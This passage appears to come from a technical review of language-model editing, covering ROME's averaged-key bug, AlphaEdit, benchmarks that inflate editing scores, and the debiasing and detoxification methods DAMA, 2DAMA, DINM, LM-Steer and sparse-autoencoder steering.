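intended: Λ = (v₁ − Wk̄) / (k̄ᵀC⁻¹k̄)

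in the code: Λ = (v₁ − Wk°) / (k̄ᵀC⁻¹k°)

In both versions the new weights are W + Λ(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ. The intended denominator measures the key's overlap with itself and can't be close to zero unless the key is tiny. The other denominator measures the overlap between two different keys, and if that overlap is small, the update is very large.

The two-neuron layer from ROME's derivation shows the effect, with C as the identity matrix. Let k̄ be (0.6, 0.8), as before, and k° be (0.1, 0.05). The intended denominator is 1, but the code's is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.1. The Louvre, whose key is (1, 0), should receive 0.6 times the change meant for the Eiffel Tower, but with the code's denominator it receives 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 times that change. The prompt without an opening still receives exactly the intended change, so the edit itself looks successful.

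*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) explains that the two keys differ most when the subject is the first token of the prompt, because a model's internal vectors for the first token of any text are unusual. Adding a random opening moves the subject to a later position, which gives it a very different key.

Gupta and colleagues corrected the code to use k̄ throughout and called the result r-ROME. They tested both versions on 5,000 CounterFact facts, first with a fresh GPT-J for each fact and then with all the facts in one model:

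| Version | Facts in the model | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ROME | 1 | 99.9% | 96.3% | 75.8% |
| r-ROME | 1 | 99.7% | 99.1% | 80.6% |
| Original ROME | 5,000 | 62.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% |
| r-ROME | 5,000 | 97.9% | 96.2% | 59.5% |

The corrected version of ROME avoids the sudden collapse and keeps the edits, but it does not reliably preserve neighbouring facts. On those, it prefers the true answer 59.5% of the time, where 50% would be chance. Gupta and colleagues accept that general performance still declines as edits accumulate, which they call an inherent limitation of ROME.

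Using the averaged key also leaves the problem facts largely unedited, because a user's prompt without an opening still produces the unusual key. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* proposes adding a random opening at test time too. With that change, the edits always worked on their own prompts, but on only 16.9% of paraphrases in GPT-2 XL and 32.9% in GPT-J. These facts are so rare that they hardly affect an average over thousands of facts.

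### AlphaEdit

Where r-ROME repairs a mistake, *AlphaEdit* (2024) addresses the slow damage by restricting which way the weights may move. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys to protect, and let P be the matrix that removes from any vector the part lying in directions those keys use. Then PK₀ = 0, and multiplying a weight change Δ by P leaves every protected output as it was:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

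AlphaEdit handles many facts at once, as MEMIT does. For a single fact with ROME's exact constraint, the idea amounts to replacing C⁻¹ in ROME's formula with P:

W′ = W + (v₁ − Wk₁)(Pk₁)ᵀ / (k₁ᵀPk₁)

In the two-neuron layer, protecting the Louvre's key (1, 0) means that P sets the first number of a vector to zero, so the Eiffel Tower's key (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8). The Louvre now receives none of the change, and the Eiffel Tower still moves all the way to Rome. A building with the key (0.8, 0.6) outside the protected set would receive 0.48 / 0.64, or three quarters, of the change.

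Few real layers have directions that ordinary text never uses, so an editor has to treat rarely used directions as free, which makes the protection approximate. Free directions also run out, because each additional protected key can use up another.

Results vary in later tests of how many edits AlphaEdit can sustain. In *Moir*, OLMo2 and Llama 3 kept their general abilities through up to 20,000 edits, but Qwen3 did so only with a different protected sample. Keeping general abilities doesn't mean the edits worked, and in the comparison by Yang, Tang and colleagues, nearly all of 3,000 zsRE edits failed in Mistral and Qwen. These results from newer models suggest that anyone using AlphaEdit would have to test it on each model and choose the protected sample carefully.

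### When the test gives away part of the answer

Many high editing scores come from tests that are easier than ordinary use. One reason is teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer as it predicts each new one. If the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model gets the first name wrong, it is still given the correct first name before it predicts the surname. The test also stops at the length of the correct answer, so it doesn't check what the model would have written next.

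In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed these aids. Their QAEdit benchmark has 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering sets. They edited only answers the model had got wrong, and another language model judged the new answers. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% on Llama 2 Chat, compared with about 96% on the usual tests.

To find the cause, the researchers changed one condition at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a fine-tuning method, and WISE stores edits in a side memory.

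| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% | 90.8% |
| Instructions before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 83.8% |
| Model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 59.2% |
| Language model judges the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 48.2% |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 10.8% |

The largest drop comes from letting the model decide when to stop. An edited model may answer correctly and then keep repeating the name or add something false. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". A strict judge marks this as wrong, even though the model gave the edited answer. Some of the drop therefore occurs because editors teach the model an answer without teaching it to stop there, though the reply is still wrong for the user.

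The drop also depends on which facts are edited. In the main experiments with Llama 3, ROME still scored 82.0% on zsRE and 87.7% on CounterFact under realistic conditions. The criticism applies to fine-tuning as much as to ROME. The experiments did not include AlphaEdit or systems that put facts in the prompt.

The researchers wrote 1,000 QAEdit facts into each of three models one at a time. Models edited with the corrected version of ROME then answered 0.1% of the edited questions correctly, and those edited with MEMIT at most 0.2%. Gupta and colleagues had reported 97.9% for corrected ROME after 5,000 edits in GPT-J. That result did not carry over to newer models and harder facts, and their measure was also easier, because it only required the new answer to be more probable than the old one. Fine-tuned models kept 22.9% to 53.1% of their edits but answered at most 20.4% of unrelated questions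 correctly. MEMIT did best with all the facts in one batch, but no method the researchers tried in batches reached 30% at 1,000 edits.

Whether an edited model answers correctly can also depend on the format of the question. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edits made using zsRE questions failed about 70% of the time when the researchers turned the question into a sentence to complete. One edited model answered "Harvard" when asked which college the musician Herb Pomeroy attended, but completed a sentence about his college with "Oxford University".

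*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) adds tests in which the new answer should not appear. A model edited to say that the capital of Kenya is Mombasa should not complete "The capital of Kenya is not" with "Mombasa". Using tests of negation and fact-checking, the paper finds that even leading editing methods often succeed through shortcuts. It compares these to adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to force a particular output. Such shortcuts would explain why an edited model can pass every direct question and still fail on implied facts.

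### Further training after an edit

Later fine-tuning usually weakens edits, some kinds more than others. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* compares edits before and after full fine-tuning and two lighter kinds, LoRA and its variant DoRA, in GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and Llama 2. AlphaEdit's edits decayed more than MEMIT's. The paper suggests this is because AlphaEdit protects old knowledge by placing new facts in directions that the old knowledge doesn't use, and fine-tuning can overwrite those directions without penalty. With MEND, the share of edits lost grew with the number of edits.

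Fine-tuning sometimes made edits more effective. After 1,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL, full fine-tuning on unrelated data raised efficacy by 3.37 percentage points, so some edits that had failed began to work. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) compares edited facts with facts the model learned in its original training. It removes anything related to the edits from the fine-tuning data, so that direct contradiction can't cause forgetting. How well an edited fact survived depended on both the editing method and the task, so one test on one fine-tuning task is a poor guide to how long a correction will last.

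### What is known for models designed to be edited

The evidence for factual edits in Backpacks is much more limited. It consists of the samples from the MacBook edit and the tests in which Hewitt, Chen and colleagues trained on one sentence per fact. Their test paragraphs are longer and more natural than CounterFact prompts, but the score is the probability of the right name at the end of a given text, so it doesn't show what the model would write next or whether it would later contradict the fact.

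The design suggests how edits would fare on harder questions. An edited sense acts only where its token occurs, so an edit to "Kenya" that makes Mombasa the capital should have no effect on "the capital of the country where Kisumu lies". If a question names Kenya and asks for the governor of the capital's county, the edited sense should act, but it would raise the score of "Mombasa" when the answer should be a person's name.

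The Backpack might get implied facts right if it wrote out the intermediate step. Once "Mombasa" is in the text, that word's senses affect what follows. Step-by-step reasoning raised ROME's score on MQuAKE from 7.4% to 19.9%, but a Backpack with 170 million parameters may be too weak to reason this way.

Backpacks might handle many successive edits better than transformers edited with ROME. ROME writes every fact into the same matrix, whereas a Backpack has separate sense vectors for each token, so editing "Kenya" doesn't change the vectors for "France". Sense fine-tuning trains at most 12 senses per example, so 1,000 facts would change at most 12,000 of about 804,000 sense vectors, or 1.5%. However, edits to names that share tokens could interfere with one another. "Nauru", for example, contains the token "aur", which can occur in other words.

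The main Backpack studies did not test these predictions. Neither Hewitt and colleagues nor Skianis and colleagues report results on RippleEdits or MQuAKE, whole articles written after a factual edit, long series of factual edits, or whether such edits survive fine-tuning. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues trained on sets of facts at once but did not add facts one after another to the same model.

For codebook and concept bottleneck language models, Tamkin and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Madsen and colleagues do not report even the basic test of replacing one fact with another. Steerling's diffusion design does not appear to prevent such edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports a RippleEdits test with 100 popular subjects, in which edited diffusion models scored within or above the range of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 on successful edits. The number of successful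 edits varied from 18 to 99 between conditions, so the scores come from different sets of facts. Those edits also changed the weights of models without a concept module, whereas an editor working on Steerling would first need a unit that holds the fact.

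## Debiasing and detoxification

An editor can check a factual edit by asking for the fact, but bias and toxicity have no single right answer to check. A model may stop producing biased or toxic text on the test prompts and still be able to produce it on others. A single MLP neuron illustrates the difference between hiding a behaviour and removing it. The neuron's output is its activation n times its output vector w. Suppose w adds 2 to a slur's logit per unit of activation, and an angry comment raises n to 3, so the neuron adds 6. Training that lowers n to 0.2 on such comments cuts this to 0.4 but leaves w unchanged, so a prompt that raises n back to 3 restores the 6. If an edit to w reduces the effect to 0.5 per unit, the neuron adds only 1.5 even when n is 3.

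### Gender bias in the LLaMA models

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, applied the ideas behind ROME to gender bias in LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Their method, DAMA, needed a measure that separates a word's meaning from its stereotype. They used profession words with two scores from earlier research, each running from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The factual score reflects the word's definition and the stereotype score its associations. "Lifeguard" has a factual score of 0 and a stereotype score of 0.6. They put the words into sentence openings that call for a pronoun and fitted

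p(he) − p(she) = a_s × stereotype score + a_f × factual score + b

For the 7B model, a_s was 0.235, a_f was 0.320 and b was 0.072. The fit therefore predicts a lead of about 21 percentage points for "he" after "lifeguard" (0.235 × 0.6 + 0.072), although the word is gender-neutral.

They ran causal tracing with noise on the profession word to find where the bias arises. Two groups of MLPs stood out, one in the lowest layers at the profession word and one in layers 18 to 25 at the last token of the prompt. They edited the upper group because it seemed to carry less factual gender and an edit there should also cover professions they had not trained on.

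For each opening, DAMA records the MLP's key at the last token and uses gradient descent to find three outputs that would make "he", "she" and "they" likely. A statistical method, partial least squares, then finds the directions in which stereotyped keys and gendered outputs vary together. The edit removes these directions from the layer's weights:

W′ = (I − P)W

where P projects a vector onto the chosen directions. If gender lay along the first of two numbers, an output of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). ROME changes the output for one key and tries to leave the others alone, whereas DAMA filters the layer's output for every input. In the 7B model, it removed 256 directions from each of nine layers.

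The WinoBias gap in the table is accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype minus accuracy on those that contradict it. The StereoSet score is the percentage of sentences in which the model prefers the stereotype, so 50 is ideal. MMLU measures academic knowledge.

| LLaMA 7B | Stereotype effect (a_s) | Factual effect (a_f) | WinoBias gap | StereoSet | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
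| Unedited | 0.235 | 0.320 | 40.3 | 71.9 | 26.1 | 30.3 |
| DAMA | −0.005 | 0.038 | 31.5 | 69.3 | 28.9 | 30.8 |
| MEMIT | 0.209 | 0.282 | 40.5 | 72.0 | 26.1 | 30.2 |
| LoRA | 0.144 | 0.261 | 34.4 | 62.9 | 51.1 | 26.6 |

DAMA almost eliminated the stereotype effect on professions outside its training set. MEMIT hardly changed it, probably because each of its edits targets one profession. MEMIT did well on gender debiasing in Hewitt, Chen and colleagues' test, but every profession tested there had its own edit. LoRA did best on StereoSet but nearly doubled perplexity.

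DAMA's main drawback was that it removed 88% of the effect of factual gender. For a word that is male by definition and has no stereotype score, the fitted lead of "he" over "she" falls from 39 points to 3, so an edited model that reads about a king would be almost as likely to continue with "she" as with "he".

The smaller WinoBias gap is also less of an improvement than it looks. If the two halves of the test are equal in size, the 7B model's accuracy fell from about 79% to 73% on sentences that fit the stereotype and rose from 39% to 42% on the others. The 30B model's accuracy fell on both, from 89% to 77% and from 53% to 50%, so its gap narrowed only because it lost more accuracy on the sentences that fit the stereotype. Limisiewicz and colleagues describe general performance as almost unaffected, which fits the 7B model better than the 65B one, whose accuracy on the easier of two sets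 of science exam questions fell from 73.9% to 67.7%.

### Gender that a model should keep

Models need some information about gender. A chatbot should keep using the pronouns a user has stated, and a model can't identify the first woman to win a Nobel Prize if it ignores the word "woman". Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil therefore revised their method in *Dual Debiasing* (2025) to erase stereotypes but keep factual gender information.

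The new version, 2DAMA, builds on LEACE, which makes the smallest change to a set of vectors that removes their linear correlation with a given label. The researchers collect a stereotype signal from 219 professions and a factual signal from 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen". They then measure how strongly each direction relates to each signal, and use a threshold chosen by experiment to decide which directions to erase. Their proof that factual gender survives requires the two signals to occupy separate directions and to be independent given the model's internal vector. They think a real model is unlikely to meet these conditions, and their results support this. The percentages below are the fall in each coefficient relative to the unedited model.

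| Model | Method | Stereotype effect removed | Factual effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | DAMA | 38% | 34% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2DAMA | 45% | 40% |
| Llama 2 13B | DAMA | 59% | 50% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2DAMA | 51% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | DAMA | 74% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2DAMA | 47% | 37% |

2DAMA is more selective in the 13B and 8B models, but it removes more than a third of the factual effect in every model. In Llama 3 8B, it reduces the WinoBias gap from 36.8 to 18.7, but lowers accuracy on the two sets of science questions by 3.6 and 2.0 points.

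These measures don't test whether a model stays consistent with a pronoun already in the text. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues tested this and found that their gender edits to a Backpack's sense vectors caused no measurable harm. The design helps, because editing the senses of "nurse" doesn't change those of "he" or "king". But a Backpack needs a separate edit for each profession, while DAMA also works on professions it wasn't fitted on. DAMA can do this because it filters every input, which is also why it affects "king".

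### What a projection leaves behind

In 2019, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg warned that projecting gender out of word embeddings can hide the bias without removing it, because the bias can still be recovered from the remaining vectors. For example, suppose two words associated with men have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two associated with women have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so no single direction separates them and a linear method finds nothing to remove. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for the first group and −1 for the second, and a later MLP, which is not linear, could use this difference.

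DAMA filters only the outputs of the MLPs it edits, so gender information that earlier layers and attention have added to the residual stream stays there and can still affect the model's predictions.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, address the first problem, information that only a nonlinear probe can find. An encoder e turns the model's vector x into an erased vector z, and a decoder d rebuilds x from z together with the concept's label c. Training minimises

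|x − d(e(x), c)|² + λ × HSIC(z, c)

HSIC measures statistical dependence, including nonlinear dependence, and is zero only when z and c are independent. The decoder gets gender from c, so z does not have to encode it, but z must encode everything else.

The experiments used short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions, represented as vectors from BERT, an older language model. After erasure, nonlinear probes predicted gender correctly about 56% of the time, close to the 53.7% that always guessing "male" would achieve. A second probe still predicted the profession correctly in about 74% of cases. The best earlier method, which also used the profession labels, reached about 61% at the same level of erasure. On vectors from a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the gender probe reached about 63%, so erasure was less complete.

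The method's guarantee assumes that gender is independent of everything else in the text. In real biographies, profession is a clue to gender, so erasing gender completely also removes some information about profession. In simulated data, Simai and colleagues found that this loss grew gradually as the dependence increased and affected only the content tied to the erased concept. The biography test also measures what a classifier can read from a model's vectors, not how the model writes about nurses.

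### Editing a toxic layer

Detoxification raises the same question about training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more probable. In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cite Lee and colleagues' finding that DPO suppresses the activations of toxic parameters but leaves the parameters in place, which corresponds to lowering n and keeping w. Their own analysis suggests that both DPO and ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers work this way. They propose changing the toxic parameters directly.

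Toxicity here means giving harmful help, such as explaining how to counterfeit money. Their benchmark, SafeEdit, combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 attack prompts, texts that try to talk a model out of refusing. Their method, DINM, needs one attack with a safe and an unsafe answer:

1. It runs both answers through the model and picks the layer where their hidden states are furthest apart. This is the "toxic layer".
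2. It trains only the second matrix of that layer's MLP, the one that holds the vectors w, for a few steps. One loss makes the safe answer more probable, and another keeps the response to a harmless request unchanged.

DINM also appends an instruction to every user's request, asking the model to give the right response if the request is reasonable. This instruction alone can produce some refusals.

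The safety scores below are the percentages of answers that the researchers' own classifier labelled safe. Fluency measures how varied the text is, and question answering and summarising test general ability. FT-L fine-tunes a single layer.

| Model | Editor | Safe on the edited attack | Safe on a new question and attack | Fluency | Question answering | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
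| Llama 2 7B Chat | None | 44.4 | 21.2 | 6.66 | 55.2 | 22.3 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | FT-L | 97.7 | 38.8 | 6.44 | 55.7 | 22.4 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | DINM | 96.0 | 77.5 | 5.28 | 53.4 | 20.2 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 41.3 | 48.7 | 5.34 | 51.2 | 16.4 |
| Mistral 7B | MEND | 88.7 | 56.4 | 4.42 | 54.8 | 17.7 |
| Mistral 7B | DINM | 95.4 | 93.6 | 4.58 | 47.5 | 13.0 |

DINM generalised to new attacks far better than the other editors did, and it cost Mistral about a fifth of its summarising score.

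A classifier that looks for harmful content will also rate nonsense as safe. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied DINM to six models and found answers such as "Car. Car. Car." in place of refusals. At one fairly strong setting, DINM eliminated nearly all unsafe answers to 50 SafeEdit items, but Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 7B produced almost nothing but repetition. Only Qwen2 7B avoided noticeable repetition. Weaker settings caused less repetition in Mistral but left more unsafe answers. These results are a reason to doubt the Mistral scores in the table, though they don't prove that the scores came from repetition, since settings matter so much.

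Dong and colleagues counted both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge safety. They edited each model to correct ten unsafe behaviours, one after another. Failures fell steadily only in Llama 2 7B. Three models collapsed into repetition, Ministral gave more unsafe answers as the edits interfered with one another, and Qwen2 deteriorated after eight edits. For most models, edits made in English did little to protect against the same attacks in eight other languages. Their repetition detector catches only extreme cases, so it may have missed milder damage.

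### Steering away from toxic text

Most steering studies use RealToxicityPrompts and score how offensive the model's continuations are, which is closer to the angry forum comment than SafeEdit is. LM-Steer, the method of Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, works at the very end of the model. If c is the final internal vector and e is a token's output embedding, the new logit is

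c·(e + εWe) = c·e + ε(c·We)

The edit adds εWe to each word's output embedding e, where W is a matrix trained on toxic and non-toxic comments and ε sets the strength. For example, if a slur has the embedding (0, 3), W turns this into (0, −3), and ε is 0.5, the slur's logit falls from 6 to 3 when the context vector c is (1, 2), but by only 0.75 when c is (1, 0.5). A blacklist would subtract the same amount in both contexts. Because no layer follows the edit, an editor can calculate the change exactly for a given c, as in a Backpack, though how the change varies across words depends on the context.

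Han and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts and scored them with Perspective API, an online toxicity classifier. Toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. For the 762-million-parameter GPT-2, it was 0.089 with LM-Steer, 0.154 with a trained blacklist and 0.210 with LoRA. The perplexities were 28.3, 18.3 and 21.1 respectively, so the least toxic text was also the least fluent. The smallest GPT-2, without steering, had a toxicity probability of 0.520 and a perplexity of 25.5. Four students who compared LM-Steer's texts with unsteered GPT-2's found them equally toxic in 56.5% of cases, preferred LM-Steer's in 24.5% and preferred GPT-2's in 19.0%. This difference is much smaller than the one in the classifier's scores, but the students compared single texts, while toxicity probability depends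 on the worst of 25.

*DESTEIN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a contrastive steering method that pairs the model's own most toxic texts with polite paraphrases by GPT-4. The method adds the average difference in activations between them to each attention head, more strongly where a probe separates toxic from harmless text well. On the same version of GPT-2, toxicity probability fell from 0.567 to 0.061 and perplexity rose from 27.3 to 37.8. In the 13B Llama 2, toxicity probability fell from 0.560 to 0.190 and perplexity rose only from 17.0 to 20.3. Like Han and colleagues, Li, Jiang and colleagues used Perspective API, but half of their GPT-2 prompts were toxic, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

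Sparse autoencoders let an editor choose a feature for profanity. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) ran a list of offensive words through autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They kept the features that activated and had relevant descriptions, then subtracted those features' directions during generation. They scored continuations of 1,199 difficult prompts with Detoxify, an open-source classifier.

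In GPT-2 Small, toxicity fell almost to zero at the two highest strengths, but from a strength of 1.5 upwards a GPT-4o-mini judge rated nearly all the text incoherent. Accuracy on seven benchmarks barely changed even at the highest strength, and the largest drop was about 6%. The benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a model can still score well on them when it can no longer write coherent text. Gemma did much better, with average toxicity falling to 0.11, lower than with DPO, LM-Steer or a prompt. Its fluency stayed roughly stable, and its largest benchmark drop was about 2%.

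A larger autoencoder worked less well for Gemma because it had split the toxic feature into several narrower ones. Adding their directions together made up most of the loss. Goyal and colleagues also dispute that removal should be the goal, because they want a model to stop producing slurs but still be able to explain why slurs are harmful. A steered Gemma chatbot could still explain this when they questioned it.

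Simai and colleagues adapted their erasure method to steering by adding the difference between two decoded versions of the final vector:

h′ = h + β(d(e(h), non-toxic) − d(e(h), toxic))

On Qwen2.5 7B, again scored with Detoxify, the nonlinear method cut toxicity from 0.163 to 0.074 and raised perplexity from 3.44 to 3.81. Plain activation addition reached 0.076 at a perplexity of 4.03 and strayed slightly further from the prompt's topic, so the nonlinear method is a modest improvement on a much simpler one. Stronger steering reduced toxicity to 0.018 but doubled the original perplexity, to 6.86. This version also keeps the original h, so it counteracts the toxic information without erasing it. A prompt's topic alone predicted its toxicity 71.4% of the time, against 50% by chance, which limits how much toxicity any method can erase without changing the topic.

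### The results side by side

Each row compares a method with its own baseline. The last column says whether it can also be compared with another row.

| Task | Method and model | Gain | Cost | Baseline in the same study | Comparable with another row? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiasing | DAMA, Llama 3 8B | Stereotype effect 0.262 to 0.069 | Factual effect 0.333 to 0.090; science questions 67.1% to 64.6% | Unedited model | Yes, with 2DAMA |
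| Debiasing | 2DAMA, Llama 3 8B | Stereotype effect 0.262 to 0.140 | Factual effect 0.333 to 0.209; science questions 67.1% to 63.5% | DAMA | Yes, with DAMA |
| Debiasing | Backpack 170M, gender sense reduced by hand | Bias ratio 4.34 to 2.16 | Not reported | Embedding projection in a 124M transformer, 7.02 to 6.72 | No, different measure |
| Debiasing | Backpack 350M, gender sense removed | Average log ratio 1.29 to 0.96 | Perplexity changed by less than 0.004 | Another type of Backpack | No, different measure |
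| Debiasing | Backpack 170M, sense fine-tuning | 12.0 points more gender texts passed | General loss up by at most 0.001% | LoRA, 0.8 points fewer | No, different measure |
| Detoxification | DINM, Mistral 7B | Safe answers to new attacks 48.7% to 93.6% (SafeEdit classifier) | Summarising 16.4 to 13.0; question answering 51.2 to 47.5 | MEND, 56.4% | No, different task |
| Detoxification | LM-Steer, GPT-2 762M | Toxicity probability 0.089 (Perspective API) | Perplexity 28.3 | LoRA, 0.210 at 21.1 | No, only non-toxic prompts |
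| Detoxification | DeStein, GPT-2 762M | Toxicity probability 0.567 to 0.061 (Perspective API) | Perplexity 27.3 to 37.8 | Self-Detoxify, 0.235 at 40.7 | No, half the prompts toxic |
| Detoxification | Autoencoder steering, Gemma 2 2B | Average toxicity down to 0.11 (Detoxify) | Largest benchmark drop about 2% | DPO and LM-Steer, both more toxic | No, different model and prompts |
| Detoxification | Nonlinear steering, Qwen2.5 7B | Average toxicity 0.163 to 0.074 (Detoxify) | Perplexity 3.44 to 3.81 | Activation addition, 0.076 at 4.03 | No, different model and prompts |
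| Detoxification | Toxicity unit, concept bottleneck Llama 3 8B | Reply follows the setting in 91% of cases | Not reported | None | No, different task |
| Detoxification | Steerling-8B, two interventions | Harmful answers 80% to 29% (judge not named) | Not reported | A fine-tuned LLaMA 8B | No, different prompts and judge |

Only the first two rows use the same model, test and metric. The toxicity results can't be used to rank Steerling against the dense models, because it was tested on requests for harmful help and they were mostly tested on the beginnings of offensive texts. SafeEdit is closer in subject to Steerling's test, but its attack prompts make it harder. The Backpack debiasing rows report very small side effects or none, on models with less than a twentieth of the parameters of Llama 3 8B.

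### Whether the behaviour comes back

Dong and colleagues showed that a detoxified dense model can fail when the editor adds more edits or the user changes language. The studies of editable-by-design models test much less. In Hewitt, Chen and colleagues' test of rewording, most of the gender texts still failed, and Guide Labs tried harmful requests on Steerling. Neither study describes testing prompts written by an attacker who knows about the intervention and tries to get around it, or training the model further after the edit to see whether the behaviour returns. The 2023 Backpack study and Sun and colleagues' work on toxicity units don't either.

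The Backpack's formulas suggest that the bias may return with further training. Training pulls a sense towards the word that comes next, and the pull is stronger when the sense's weight α is larger. Emptying the gender sense of "nurse" leaves α unchanged, so fine-tuning the sense vectors on ordinary text, where "she" often follows "nurse", would push that sense back towards "she". The editor could freeze that sense, but training could still move the other fifteen senses of "nurse" in the same direction.
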